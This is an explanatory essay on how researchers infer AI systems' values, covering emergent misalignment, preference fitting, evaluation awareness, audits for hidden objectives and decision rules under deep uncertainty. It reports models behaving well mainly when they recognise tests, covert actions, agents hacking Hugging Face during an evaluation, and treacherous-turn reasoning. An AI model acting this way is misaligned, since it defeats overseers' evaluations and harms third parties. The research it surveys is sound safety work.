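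Wang and colleagues looked for such a persona inside GPT-4o using a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler patterns. They labelled one of these patterns "toxic persona". Adding it to the normal model's activity made the model's answers malicious, and subtracting it from the misaligned models' activity improved their answers. The phrase "bad boy persona" also appeared in the written reasoning of some misaligned models.

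Nadaf tested the explanation on a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct. He told the model that a speaker was either reckless or careful, had it read the same answers in both cases, and recorded how its internal activity differed. The difference was similar across four unrelated topics. When he removed this component of the activity throughout fine-tuning on bad data, the share of misaligned answers fell from 27.7% to zero, while removing a random component of the same size had no effect. Adding the component to the original model raised the share to as much as 45.4%.

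Nadaf contrasts the persona account with the possibility that broad misalignment is a side effect, because some of the parameters that training changes also affect unrelated behaviour. He found that spreading a fixed number of bad examples over four subjects produced more misalignment. This fits the persona account, because a speaker who is wrong about medicine, money, sport and code gives better evidence of bad character than one who is wrong only about medicine. But removing the component also stopped the model from learning the bad behaviour it was trained on, so the intervention may have blocked more than a persona. And in his training runs on code, the security-course version produced at least as much misalignment as the plain version, contrary to Betley and colleagues' result. Nadaf worked alone and studied only one model.

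*Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) objects that the persona explanations rely entirely on tools for examining a model's internal activity, and that these tools require subjective choices. This objection applies to the label "toxic persona", which researchers chose after looking at text that triggered the pattern, but less to the security-course comparison, which needed no such tools. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (2026), Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues found that a model's internal activity before fine-tuning could predict how aligned its answers to particular questions would be afterwards. Predicting the result of training therefore requires knowing about the starting model as well as the new data.

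The rates are hard to compare because they depend on the questions, the program that judges the answers, and where researchers draw the line between good and bad answers. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) makes this point and reports tests of eight models on 3,202 items covering eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination, after training on 13 datasets. The researchers left out items on the subject of the training and compared the results with models trained on good answers to the same prompts. They found that models with almost the same overall rate could misbehave in very different ways. The researchers consider it an open question why the effects of narrow training spread so widely.

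The effect can apparently be undone. After Wang and colleagues trained a misaligned model on 200 harmless examples, their tests no longer detected misalignment. But Domingues and colleagues cite work in which some remedies only hid the problem. The models passed standard tests but still misbehaved when a prompt contained certain cues.

The experiments on internal activity are better evidence about the model's values than CoinRun is, because changing one pattern altered the model's behavior on many subjects at once, as we would expect if something like a character were guiding its answers. But nearly all the evidence is answers to questions. A recommendation to rob a bank doesn't show that the model would work towards a robbery over several weeks, or that it wants anything when nobody is asking it questions.

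### Does trained character generalise?

Developers also try to instil good character, often by training a model on a written "constitution" that describes how it should behave. *Character Training for Risk-Averse Agents* (2026) recommends describing the model's character ("I am risk-averse"), which could apply anywhere, rather than giving it rules tied to one situation ("whenever X happens, do Y"). This agrees with other work the paper cites, in which explaining values generalised better than giving rules or demonstrations. The paper also warns that making a model more cautious might, as a side effect, make it more eager for power.

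It can be hard to tell how much of a model's good behaviour comes from character training. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) describes a model that already partly followed rules about honesty and avoiding harm before its character training began. The researchers therefore added rules about cheese and about favouring America, preferences the model did not already have. If the model favoured America after training, that would show that the training had instilled a new tendency, but not how deeply the model held it.

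Some traits spread more easily than others. In *Character as a Latent Variable in Large Language Models* (2026), researchers trained models to show a trait in one subject and tested them on others, such as health and car maintenance. Flattery and confidently making things up carried over strongly, and an "evil" character less so.

Mukherjee, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Is Persona Generalization Predictable?*, measured this more precisely in five models. They trained the models to give unsafe or flattering answers on one subject, then compared how often they did so there and on a new subject. The two rates followed roughly the same line across different models and training settings:

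Φ⁻¹(rate on new subject) ≈ α + β × Φ⁻¹(rate on trained subject)

Here Φ⁻¹ turns a rate into a position on a normal curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 84% becomes 1. The constants α and β depend on the two subjects. If α were −0.5 and β were 0.6, a model that gave unsafe answers 50% of the time on the trained subject would give them about 31% of the time on the new one. A model that gave them 84% of the time on the trained subject would give them about 54% of the time on the new one.

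Mukherjee and colleagues then predicted each model's behaviour from a line fitted to the other four. These predictions typically accounted for 94% of the variation in flattery but only 67% of the variation in unsafe answers. Models trained to flatter users on legal questions flattered them about as often on other subjects.

Common adjustments to training, such as the learning rate, mostly moved a model along its line. Changing which layers were trained could alter the line. For unsafe medical advice carrying over to do-it-yourself advice, β was 0.63 when training covered only the first three layers and 0.37 when it covered only the last three. Two models could therefore learn from the same data and give unsafe medical advice equally often, yet differ in how often they gave unsafe advice about home repairs. Every subject in the experiment involved a user asking for advice, so the lines describe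 behaviour across topics. They contain no data on what a model would do if it could act without supervision, so we can't infer from them whether its character would survive that change.

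## Testing the preferences of present AI systems

A system's training history leaves its values uncertain, so researchers also test the finished system. They ask it to choose between outcomes, watch how it behaves during tasks, and examine its internal activity.

### Fitting a utility function to choices

Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025), in *Utility Engineering*, wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, from receiving a kayak to an asteroid devastating the Earth. They showed language models two outcomes at a time and asked which they would prefer, allowing only "A" or "B" as an answer. They usually asked each question ten times and also swapped the order of the options. This gave them a probability for each pair, such as an 80% chance that a model would pick the kayak over ten dollars.

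They then looked for numbers, called utilities, that would reproduce these probabilities. In their formula, the utility of an outcome x varies from one occasion to the next around an average μ(x), with variance σ²(x). The probability that the model chooses x over y is:

P(x over y) = Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

Φ gives the share of a normal curve below a point. If both variances are 0.5, an outcome wins 84% of the time when its average is one unit higher than the other's, and 98% of the time when it is two units higher.

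A model can fail this test, because some sets of answers don't fit any utilities. If a model usually prefers a parrot to a kayak, a kayak to a horse and a horse to a parrot, no average utilities can reproduce all three preferences. A model that picked its preference in each pair at random would have circular preferences like these in a quarter of all triples. Mazeika and colleagues tested 23 models, and the largest had them in less than 1%. Utilities also predicted the answers of larger models better, including their answers to held-back comparisons.

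Larger models came closer to valuing a gamble at the average utility of its possible results. When asked open questions, such as which painting they would save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that language models have value systems "in a meaningful sense".

Consistency is weaker evidence of real preferences than it seems. If a program always chose the option that came first alphabetically, its choices would never form a cycle and would fit a utility function perfectly, but we would not conclude that it cared about the options. The formula also assumes that a model picks what it prefers, apart from random error, and behaviour alone can't establish that. The question about paintings is a better test because it checks whether a ranking carries over to a different kind of question, though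 the model still only has to give an answer.

Some of the rankings were disturbing. GPT-4o's answers implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. To calculate such exchange rates, the researchers fitted a curve to the utility of saving N lives in each country:

U(N) = a ln(N) + b

If a is the same for two countries, one life in one country equals e^((difference in b) / a) lives in the other. With a = 1, a difference of 2.3 gives an exchange rate of ten to one, and a difference of 4.6 gives a hundred to one. A slight shift in the answers can therefore change the exchange rate a lot.

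### How the question affects the answer

Mazeika and colleagues tested whether GPT-4o's rankings changed when the questions were presented differently. They translated the questions into six other languages, added typing errors, relabelled the options and placed the questions inside long software logs. The rankings stayed much the same, but every version forced the model to choose one of the options.

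Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Randomness, Not Representation*, gave GPT-4o similar comparisons between lives in 11 countries but added an option for no preference, which it chose every time. Without that option, it again ranked some countries above others.

Both results can be right. A nearly indifferent model may still habitually favor one option when forced to choose, and the experiment then records that habit as a preference. On the other hand, "no preference" may be what developers have taught the model to say about a sensitive subject. Mazeika and colleagues note that a model may deny valuing one country's people over another's if asked directly. We can't infer from either experiment what GPT-4o would do if it were dispatching ambulances.

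Khan and colleagues found the same sensitivity in less dramatic cases. They gave five models 180 questions from an international opinion survey, then reversed the order of the answers or asked for a number instead of words. These changes often shifted a model's answers by more than the typical difference between countries. In a simulated hiring task, asking models to explain their reasons before rating cover letters considerably changed some of their apparent cultural preferences. The researchers acknowledge that their experiments are limited and don't claim that such tests are worthless.

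People's choices also depend on context, so a model's sensitivity to context doesn't show that it has no preferences. *Do LLMs Choose Like Humans?* (2026) tested how models choose between ordinary and premium products. The average model was more than twice as likely to choose the premium product when the prompt suggested pleasure as when it suggested practicality. Describing the purchase as a special treat had a large effect, and paying with a gift card had a small one. If a few words about a treat can change a choice this much, we should be cautious about predicting what a model would do in circumstances that nobody has described to it.

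### Questions about cosmic norms

A small experiment in 2026 tested models in the most unfamiliar circumstances so far. In 30 invented scenarios, models chose between protecting human welfare, reducing suffering and following the norms of a "cosmic host", Bostrom's term for whatever powers dominate the universe at the largest scale. Google's Gemini 3 Pro put the cosmic norms first in 18% of its answers and last in 66%. After reading a document premised on a 90% chance that such a host exists, it put them first in 35%. The same document raised the figure for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 by only 3 percentage points.

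Another document described a way of choosing policies that many different agents could follow, without mentioning aliens or simulations. It raised Gemini's figure by 25 points, more than the document about the host did. This suggests that Gemini was responding to the reasoning as well as to the science fiction, although the experimenter could not rule out that it was matching patterns in the text.

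The experimenter called the work exploratory and gave several other reasons for caution. Most models went through each scenario only three times. At that rate, Gemini's rise of 17 points amounts to about 15 answers out of 90, and repeated answers to the same scenario are hardly independent. Language models also wrote the scenarios, borrowing from science fiction and myth, so the test may have measured how one model responds to another's fiction. The models only read the documents before answering, and training them on the same ideas might have had a different effect. The results are some evidence of how easily a prompt can influence a model, but very weak evidence of how it would treat an alien civilization.

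### Stated and revealed preferences

Economists usually trust people's choices more than their stated preferences, because people bear the consequences of their choices. Researchers have tried to distinguish between choices and stated preferences in language models too, with mixed success.

*Mind the Gap* (Mahajan, Kendiukhov and colleagues, 2026) compared two rankings of 16 values, such as truthfulness and privacy, for each of 24 models. One ranking came from asking the model to compare the values in pairs, and the other from its decisions in 3,000 written dilemmas. How well the two rankings matched depended on which answers the researchers allowed. When Llama 3.1 405B, a large model from Meta, had to choose in both tasks, the correlation was about 0.2. When it could answer "depends" or "equal" in the pairwise comparisons, and the researchers left those answers out of the ranking, the correlation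 rose to about 0.7. When models could also give such answers in the dilemmas, the correlation for many of them fell to around zero or below, because they made too few definite choices to produce a reliable ranking.

One could therefore use the same models to argue that language models act on their stated values or that they don't. The dilemmas were also hypothetical, so the "revealed" preferences were really answers to more detailed questions. Mahajan and colleagues put a model's stated ranking into its instructions, but this did not reliably make its choices match the ranking, and for Claude models it made the match worse.

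In *AI Revealed Preferences*, Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) had 20 models choose tasks and then do them. The models chose a shorter version of a task more often when it was tedious, such as converting temperatures, than when it was creative, such as writing metaphors. This difference was larger in more capable models. The models also avoided questions whose honest answer the person asking would not want to hear. The size of this effect implies that, other things being equal, they would pick such a question over one with no unwelcome answer only about 14% of the time.

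The models' favourite questions were those the researchers had built from what models write when free to write about anything, mostly abstract reflections on subjects such as memory and attention. Wang and colleagues call this a preference for "leisure", and think that this and several other preferences emerged without anyone training for them. They could not test this directly because they had no access to the models before fine-tuning. A simpler explanation may be that a model tends to pick the question whose answer it is already most inclined to write.

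It is also unclear how much is at stake for the model. A person who agrees to sort 160 words loses time they could have spent on something else. Having to do the task matters to a model only if it cares what it does next, which is part of what the experiment is meant to test.

More capable models gave more consistent answers in this experiment too, but the strength of the evidence depends on how one treats models that tend to pick the first option, or the second, because of its position. Mazeika and colleagues interpret this habit as a way to express indifference when a model isn't allowed to state it, and average it out. Wang and colleagues keep it in their main measure of consistency because they think circular choices are incoherent whatever the cause. When they excluded the models with the strongest habits, the trend weakened for everyday questions, and there was no clear trend for tasks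 from different occupations.

### Beliefs, costs and effort

A choice depends on what an agent believes as well as on what it wants. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, tried to separate the two in medical diagnosis. They asked GPT-5 and two other models how likely a patient was to have a condition, and separately asked them to make a diagnosis or defer the decision. If we ignore the option to defer, a model that minimises expected cost should diagnose the illness when its probability p satisfies:

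p > cost of a false alarm / (cost of a false alarm + cost of a missed illness)

If a model diagnoses illness whenever it reports a probability above 10%, its choices imply that it considers a missed illness nine times as bad as a false alarm. But if it reports 10% when it believes 50%, its choices imply that it considers the two mistakes equally bad. Yamin and colleagues asked for the probabilities in several ways, and their results did not change significantly.

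Researchers found that the AI models they tested made fairly consistent decisions, but described their own trade-offs poorly and had difficulty adopting a trade-off that the user asked for.

Fitted preferences can also predict a model's answers without predicting how hard it will work. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, fitted utilities to the choices of seven models and correctly predicted about 94% of the choices they had held back. However, according to Wang and colleagues, using those preferences to encourage better performance had no reliable effect. A person who strongly preferred one outcome to another would usually make some effort to bring it about.

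*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports another gap, between preferences fitted to models' answers and the models' choices in games. It compares the two only in the final round, when there is nothing left to plan for, so differences in how far ahead the models were thinking could not explain a mismatch. Predictions based on the fitted preferences still differed from the models' choices, most consistently in how much money the models earned for themselves.

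### Conduct under observation

All of these tests become less informative if the model recognises them as tests. The model could then behave well to mislead its testers, which is adversarial Goodhart. But it could also have learned to behave well only in situations that look like tests, simply because developers rewarded it in those situations.

If a hostile system might recognise tests, good behaviour in them is weaker evidence that a system isn't hostile. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a system is hostile, and that hostile systems never recognise tests and misbehave in 5% of them. If the system behaves well in 100 tests, the chance that it is hostile falls below 0.1%. Now suppose that one in five hostile systems recognises every test and behaves well in all of them. After 100 clean tests, the chance that the system is hostile is still about 2.2%, and even a million more would hardly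 reduce it.

In September 2025, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI systems for deception, reported that the rate at which a model's written reasoning treated its situation as a test rose from 2% to 20.6% during one experimental training run. They also found evidence that models take fewer covert actions when they think they are being tested. When they trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert actions, its rate of such actions fell from 13% to 0.4%, but they could not rule out that part of the drop came from the model recognising the tests.

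Later that month, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 4.5 had remarked on being tested in about 13% of its conversations with an automated tester. The figures come from different models and tests, so they don't show which model was more aware of being tested. Both figures may also be too low, because a model can recognise a test without mentioning it.

Evaluation awareness is a bigger problem when a test has an obvious right answer, as the tests that matter most for safety usually do. Wang and colleagues point out that in most of their experiments it is far from obvious which choice would make a model look good. Lying would clearly look bad to testers, but it is harder to predict whether they would prefer a model to sort words or write metaphors.

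### Inferring a motive from records

Investigators sometimes have records of behaviour that nobody planned as a test of motives. In July 2026, OpenAI agents being evaluated for their hacking ability broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined the agents' actions, reasoning and collaboration. The agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files.

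METR concluded that the agents seemed to have attacked primarily to understand how the evaluation's scoring program worked, rather than to steal the answers, as one might assume. That conclusion leaves room for other motives, and the roughly 700 agents that took part may not all have had the same one.

Messages that agents send one another to coordinate their work are probably better evidence than their answers to an interviewer afterwards, but an agent may still leave out some of its reasons or describe them badly. Even if METR is right about the motive, we don't know what the agents wanted for its own sake. An agent might study a scoring program to get a higher score, to finish its task or to avoid failing, and these goals could lead to different behaviour elsewhere.

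### Looking for preferences inside a model

Internal evidence might help with these problems, because a model may have less control over its internal activity than over what it says. Mazeika and colleagues recorded a model's internal activity while it read about an outcome, then trained a simple program (a linear probe) to predict the outcome's utility from that activity. In larger models, the probe's predictions accounted for the model's choices almost as well as utilities fitted directly to its answers.

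A successful probe shows that the information is present in the model, but not that the model uses it to choose. Researchers get stronger evidence by changing the model's internal activity and seeing whether its behaviour changes, as in the experiments on emergent misalignment. Anthropic's researchers did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 by suppressing internal patterns associated with recognising a test. In some tests the model then misbehaved more often, which suggests that it had behaved well partly because it recognised that it was being tested.

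It is hard to judge how well such methods find hidden goals, because researchers usually don't know the correct answer. *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) solved this problem by training a model to have a known objective, which was to do whatever it believed reward models would rate highly, including odd things such as adding chocolate to recipes. The model also did things it believed reward models would favor but that training had never rewarded, as one would expect if it had learned a general objective instead of a list of habits.

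Four teams that did not know the objective then investigated the model. Three of them found it, using methods that included studying the model's internal activity, questioning it and searching its training data. The fourth team, which could only talk to the model, did not. This is good evidence that an audit can discover an objective that a model does not disclose. It is weaker evidence for interpretability in particular, because the successful teams could also search the training data, which might have been enough.

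Sheshadri and co-authors extended this approach in *AuditBench* (2026). They planted 14 kinds of hidden behaviour across 56 models, none of which would admit to the behaviour when asked directly. An automated investigator then examined the models with different sets of tools. Interpretability tools sometimes helped, but the investigator did best with tools that only questioned the model from outside. Some tools that worked well on their own did not help the investigator much, and its success also depended heavily on how the researchers had trained the behaviour into the model.

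Another difficulty is that a model's preferences may change with the persona it is imitating. If so, a careful audit of the usual assistant may reveal little about its preferences when it plays another character. Auditors would then need to know which persona would be active in the situation that worries them, such as one in which the model had much more power.

### When nobody knows the answer

Nobody knows in advance whether an ordinary AI system has a hidden objective. Auditors who think they have found one can test the claim by predicting what the system will do in new situations, or by changing the relevant internal activity. These tests can give them good reason to believe that the objective affects the system's behaviour, although the system may have other objectives.

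An audit that finds nothing is harder to interpret. All three teams with full access found the objective in the 2025 game, so Laplace's rule would give a similar team an 80% chance of finding a similar objective. If we started with a 50% chance that a system had such a hidden objective, and the auditors never raised false alarms, a clean audit would reduce that probability to about 17%.

This calculation assumes that a real hidden objective would be as easy to find as the planted one. It might be harder, because researchers designed training to plant the objective, and the teams in the game had good reason to expect to find something. An objective that developed gradually over the whole of training might have no equally clear source in the data, and it might affect behaviour only in situations that the auditors had not thought of or could not safely create. If auditors had only a 20% chance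 of finding such an objective, the same clean audit would reduce its probability from 50% to 44%.

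## Making decisions when the estimate is weak

When auditors find no hidden objective in a company's AI system, the company still has to decide whether to release it without knowing how likely the auditors were to miss one. A civilization that received an offer from another star would face the same kind of decision with far less evidence.

### Ranges in place of single probabilities

Deep uncertainty is a state in which nobody can justify a single probability for the relevant outcomes. A person might give a coin a 50% chance of landing heads and a newly discovered civilization a 50% chance of sharing our values. The first estimate is based on the coin's shape and a long record of tosses, but the second may only mean that the person has no idea. Because of the partition problem, that ignorance does not justify choosing 50% or any other number.

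Imprecise probability uses a range or set of probabilities instead of one number. *Blurring Out Cosmic Puzzles* (2014) describes a version, defended by the philosopher James Joyce, that represents a person's beliefs as a family of probability functions. The family is like a committee whose members each have exact but different opinions, and the range for a question runs from the lowest opinion to the highest. The family also preserves comparisons that separate ranges would lose. For example, every member might think aliens are more likely to avoid injury than to enjoy music, even if the members disagree widely about both probabilities.

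Under Joyce's rule, you must prefer one action to another if every member of the committee expects it to turn out better. When the members disagree about which is better, the rule gives no answer.

A committee with too many opinions may also never learn anything. Laplace's rule of succession has the same effect as starting with two imaginary civilizations, one that has the value in question and one that lacks it. Other members could imagine two that both have it, or two that both lack it. If k out of n real civilizations turn out to have the value, the committee's estimates for the next one then run from:

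k / (n + 2) to (k + 2) / (n + 2)

With humanity as the only observation, the range is 33% to 100%. If we found nine more civilizations and seven of them had the value, the range would shrink to 67% to 83%. Suppose we also admit a member who starts with a million imaginary civilizations that lack the value, and another who starts with a million that have it. After the same ten observations, the first still estimates almost 0% and the second almost 100%. Without a limit on how stubborn members can be, no amount of evidence narrows the range, which philosophers call belief inertia.

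Excluding priors that barely respond to evidence solves the problem, but someone has to choose the cutoff, and the evidence doesn't determine where it should be. Critics of imprecise probability can fairly object that this brings back some of the arbitrariness that ranges were supposed to avoid. Defenders can reply that setting a cutoff is a weaker assumption than choosing a single probability.

### One decision under three rules

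Suppose an unfamiliar AI system or alien civilization offers to take control of our affairs. We can cede control, agree to a limited, reversible exchange, or abstain. Let p be the probability that the agent shares our values. Ceding control is worth 100 if the agent shares our values and −100 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 200p − 100. The exchange is worth 20 if the agent shares our values and −5 if it doesn't, so the expected value is 25p − 5. Our evidence supports any p from 0.05 to 0.9.

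| Option | Payoff if values are shared | Payoff if not | Expected value at p = 0.05 | At p = 0.7 | At p = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cede control | +100 | −100 | −90 | +40 | +80 |
| Limited exchange | +20 | −5 | −3.75 | +12.5 | +17.5 |
| Abstain | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Abstaining is best when p is below 0.2, the exchange is best from there to about 0.54, and ceding control is best above that. All three regions lie partly inside our range, so Joyce's rule doesn't eliminate any option. A stricter standard called E-admissibility allows an option only if it is best at some p in our range, and all three options meet it. The two standards give different results if we add a fourth option, tossing a coin to choose between ceding control and abstaining. The coin has an expected value of 100p − 50, which is never the highest of the four, so E-admissibility excludes it. Joyce's rule doesn't, because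 no single alternative is better than the coin at every p in our range.

Maximin expected value chooses the option whose lowest expected value across the range is highest. The lowest values are −90 for ceding control, −3.75 for the exchange and 0 for abstaining, so we should abstain. The rule uses only the most pessimistic opinion about each option. We would still abstain if the top of the range rose from 0.9 to 0.99, because the bottom would stay the same.

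Minimax regret looks at how much we could lose by not choosing the best option. At p = 0.9, for example, the best option is worth 80 and the exchange is worth 17.5, so the exchange has a regret of 62.5. Each option's regret is largest at one end of the range:

| Option | Regret at p = 0.05 | Regret at p = 0.9 | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cede control | 90 | 0 | 90 |
| Limited exchange | 3.75 | 62.5 | 62.5 |
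| Abstain | 0 | 80 | 80 |

The exchange has the smallest maximum regret, so this rule selects it. But the rule's choice can depend on options we would never choose. Suppose we could also cede control and dismantle our defences, which would be worth +150 if the agent shared our values and −150 if it didn't. At p = 0.9 this new option is worth 120, so the exchange's regret there rises to 102.5. The largest regret for ceding control is still 90, and the new option's is 135. The rule now selects ceding control because a riskier option was added.

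Someone who trusts a single estimate of 0.7 should cede control, which has an expected value of 40, compared with 12.5 for the exchange. Acting on a single estimate is the simplest rule, but it assumes that we can defend 0.7 over other numbers in the range. At the midpoint, 0.475, the exchange is better, with an expected value of about 6.9, compared with −5 for ceding control.

All three rules also take the payoffs as given, and changing a payoff can matter more than choosing a different rule. If the payoff for losing control to a hostile agent were −1,000 instead of −100, ceding control would be worse than the exchange at every p in our range. Nate Soares expects civilizations with equally advanced technology to trade whatever their values, because fighting would be worse for both. If he is right and an exchange with an agent that doesn't share our values has a payoff of +5, the exchange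 beats abstaining at every p, even though we have learned nothing more about the agent's values.

An exchange could also help us estimate p. Suppose an agent that shares our values is four times as likely to keep the terms of an exchange as one that doesn't. Each successful exchange then multiplies the odds by four. After one, our range is about 0.17 to 0.97, and after three it is about 0.77 to 0.998, high enough for every member of the committee to favour ceding control. This assumes the exchanges are independent tests, but an agent planning a treacherous turn would keep the terms of every small exchange. If some members think the agent is like this, they will learn nothing from its good conduct, and the bottom of the range will stay at 0.05 however many exchanges succeed.

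### Consequences nobody has listed

In *Cluelessness* (2016), the philosopher Hilary Greaves starts from the observation that we can't predict most of the consequences of our actions. She distinguishes simple from complex sources of this problem. If we send a radio greeting on Tuesday instead of Wednesday, the choice of day could alter distant history, but we have no reason to expect the change to be better or worse. Greaves argues that in simple cases like this we can treat the unknown effects as equally likely to make things better or worse.

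Revealing Earth's location to a civilization is a complex case. It might bring help or an attack, and we have reasons to expect either, but we don't know how to weigh those reasons against each other. Assuming they cancel out would be a guess that they have equal weight. *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited* argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a bigger problem than she thinks. If so, the greeting may not be a safe case either.

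In *Why impartial altruists should suspend judgment under unawareness* (2025), Anthony DiGiovanni argues that we haven't thought of many of the possible outcomes, and that those we have thought of are too vague to evaluate. For example, "misaligned AI takes over" could describe an empty universe or one full of suffering. DiGiovanni proposes that we calculate an action's expected value under every plausible way of filling in the details. If neither of two actions is better under all of them, we have no justification for comparing the two.

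For example, suppose the outcomes we have listed for an exchange account for 90% of the probability and have an average value of 10, so they contribute 9 to the expected value. If the outcomes we haven't thought of could average anything from −200 to +200, they contribute between −20 and +20. The total is then between −11 and 29, so we can't say whether the exchange is better than doing nothing.

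In a 2026 summary of his argument, also titled *Cluelessness*, DiGiovanni rejects the natural reply that unknown good and bad outcomes should cancel out, which would leave the total at 9. He answers that not knowing which outweighs the other is different from knowing that they are equal. Each new possibility we discover also teaches us about the kinds we have been missing, which breaks the symmetry between unknown good and bad outcomes. Someone could still defend expecting them to cancel out before any discoveries, just as the average roll of a die is 3.5 before we throw it. But people who think about the distant future have already made many such discoveries, and some of them reversed earlier conclusions about what would do good.

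DiGiovanni has answers to several other objections:

- We have to choose something, so no two options can really be incomparable. He replies that being forced to choose doesn't give us an impartial reason for either option.
- Our intuitions are probably a little better than chance, so we can follow them. He replies that we have no direct evidence of this for consequences on a cosmic scale, and that the ideas that occur to us may be a biased sample, for instance because we notice the interesting ones.
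- People who can't compare two options can lose out through a series of trades. Someone with no preference between A and B might swap A for B, then swap B for a slightly worse version of A. He replies that this "money pump" argument relies on a principle about how to choose at each stage of a plan, which he finds less plausible than his own premises.

The hardest question for him may be when our understanding becomes too vague for a best guess. He says this happens when a comparison depends on arbitrary choices about how to fill in the details. He thinks everyday decisions avoid this problem, because we understand the mechanisms involved or have often succeeded in similar cases, but that decisions about the good of the whole cosmos don't. *The Train to Arbitraryland* objects that it is unclear where to draw this line, and that we can still make a best guess in at least some contrived cases.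 If two options differed only in whether a galaxy that nobody could ever reach again was full of suffering, it would be strange to say that we couldn't compare them.

DiGiovanni's conclusion applies only to people who want to do what is best for everyone, everywhere and at all times. Other reasons still apply, such as honesty, compassion and presumably our own survival, so a company can still have reason to refuse to release a system that might kill its users. He also thinks that what to do in practice depends on which part of his argument one rejects. People willing to ignore consequences they are clueless about should probably concentrate on nearer effects, while those who trust best guesses should try to take every strange consideration into account. Others might prefer to save their resources until they know more.

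### Cooperating with agents we will never meet

Two proposals recommend acting partly for the benefit of agents whose values nobody has observed. One is evidential cooperation in large worlds (ECL), which Caspar Oesterheld introduced in 2017 under the name "multiverse-wide cooperation". It is based on a variation of the prisoner's dilemma. Two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They get 2 points each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 3 and the other gets nothing, so each player gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

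Now suppose the other player is an exact copy of you, so you will both make the same choice. You will get 2 points if you cooperate and 1 if you defect. Defenders of ECL conclude that you should cooperate. Causal decision theorists reply that your choice has no effect on your copy's, so you still get one more point by defecting. ECL works only if its defenders are right that you should cooperate.

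If the universe is large enough, it probably contains many agents who reason somewhat as we do. Our decision to help agents with other values would then be evidence that some of those agents will do the same, without anyone having to send a message or identify a partner. Some of their help would go to values like ours.

Oesterheld argues that everyone who cooperates in this way should aim at the same compromise, an impartially weighted sum of all the cooperators' values. The cooperators are a much smaller group than all aliens. They include only agents that accept this kind of reasoning and care what happens far away, since a civilization that cares only about its own planet has no reason to take part.

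Oesterheld suggests estimating what the cooperators want by studying what people, especially those who accept this kind of reasoning, value about distant events, and by considering what values biological and cultural evolution would favour elsewhere. He expects this to provide only weak evidence. The approach also relies on social projection, because we know of only one species that has thought about ECL. Broad guesses are safer, for example that agents with large ambitions would prefer more resources to fewer.

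In a toy model, the better choice depends on how strongly agents' decisions are correlated. Suppose there are a million agents, of whom 10,000 share your values. Each can take $1 for its own values or have $3 divided equally among the values of all million agents. Your choice makes each agent who shares your values 0.2 percentage points more likely to choose the same way, and each of the others 0.1 points more likely. If you take the dollar, the expected gain for your values is about $21, mostly from like-minded agents who do the same. If you share, it is about $30, almost all of it from agents with other values. But if your influence on those other agents is only 0.06 points, sharing yields about $18, and taking the dollar is better. Even supporters of ECL disagree about the ratio between these two influences.

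Lukas Finnveden, in *How ECL changes the value of interventions that broadly benefit distant civilizations*, tries to put numbers on the idea. One such intervention would be to make an AI less spiteful, so that any aliens it met would fare better, even if its values were otherwise wrong. He asks how much more we should care about benefiting a random distant civilization if we accept ECL. His model gives:

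multiplier = 1 + ((1 − f) / f) × (b / a)

Here f is the average overlap between our values and another civilization's, measured by how much we care about benefits to its values compared with benefits to our own. The ratio b/a is our influence on civilizations that don't share our values divided by our influence on those that do.

To estimate f, Finnveden has to guess what he would value on reflection. He gives a one-third chance to something fairly simple, such as pleasure, in which case he guesses that a third of evolved civilizations with universe-wide values would agree with him. He gives a two-thirds chance to something more complex, in which case he would value benefits to other civilizations 10% as much as benefits to his own. These guesses put f at about 18%. He also guesses that b/a is about one third, which makes the multiplier about 2.5. He expects that with more thought he would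 put it between 1.5 and 10. He calls the inputs "pretty wild guesses" and advises readers not to take them too seriously.

A higher multiplier doesn't mean we should care more about distant civilizations overall. If b/a stays at one third, a multiplier of 1.5 requires an overlap of 40%, which makes helping a random civilization worth about 60% as much as helping our own. A multiplier of 10 requires an overlap of less than 4%, which makes helping a random civilization worth only about 36% as much. ECL makes the most difference to people who expect to share very few values with aliens and would otherwise hardly care about them.

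Finnveden leaves out civilizations that misaligned AI systems control, because he thinks the case for correlation with them is weaker. He estimates that including them would at most double the value of these interventions.

### Deferring to a cosmic host

In *AI Creation and the Cosmic Host*, Bostrom (2024) asks us to consider the preferences of whatever powers dominate the universe at the largest scale. He thinks such a "cosmic host" probably exists, because there are several ways it could. The universe may be large enough to contain many advanced civilizations, somebody may be simulating our world, or there may be a god. The host's members might have agreed on norms, or arrived at the same ones by predicting one another's choices.

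Bostrom gives prudential and moral reasons to respect these norms. The host may be able to reward or punish us, perhaps after we build a superintelligence that comes into contact with it. We might also owe it some deference, as a guest should follow the rules of a house even when they seem odd. And if there are moral truths that don't depend on anyone's opinion, the host's members are probably better at finding them, since they know far more than we do about almost everything else. Bostrom concludes that any superintelligence we build should be a "good cosmic citizen" that cooperates with others and doesn't insist on its own values. He also thinks the host might object to delays that greatly increased the chance that we would never build superintelligence.

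He qualifies this by noting that the host's members might be in conflict and that we don't know what its norms require. We may be able to learn its moral opinions only through our own moral thinking, though he suggests that it can help to imagine how a dispute would look to an outsider.

A 2026 critique arranges his argument as a ladder in which each step depends on those below it:

1. Some form of rationality is a good basis for thinking about aliens and superintelligent AI.
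2. At least some of these civilizations can coordinate on a large scale.
3. They have stable preferences about the universe as a whole.
4. Some of those preferences give us moral or prudential reasons to act.
5. A superintelligence could discover what they are.

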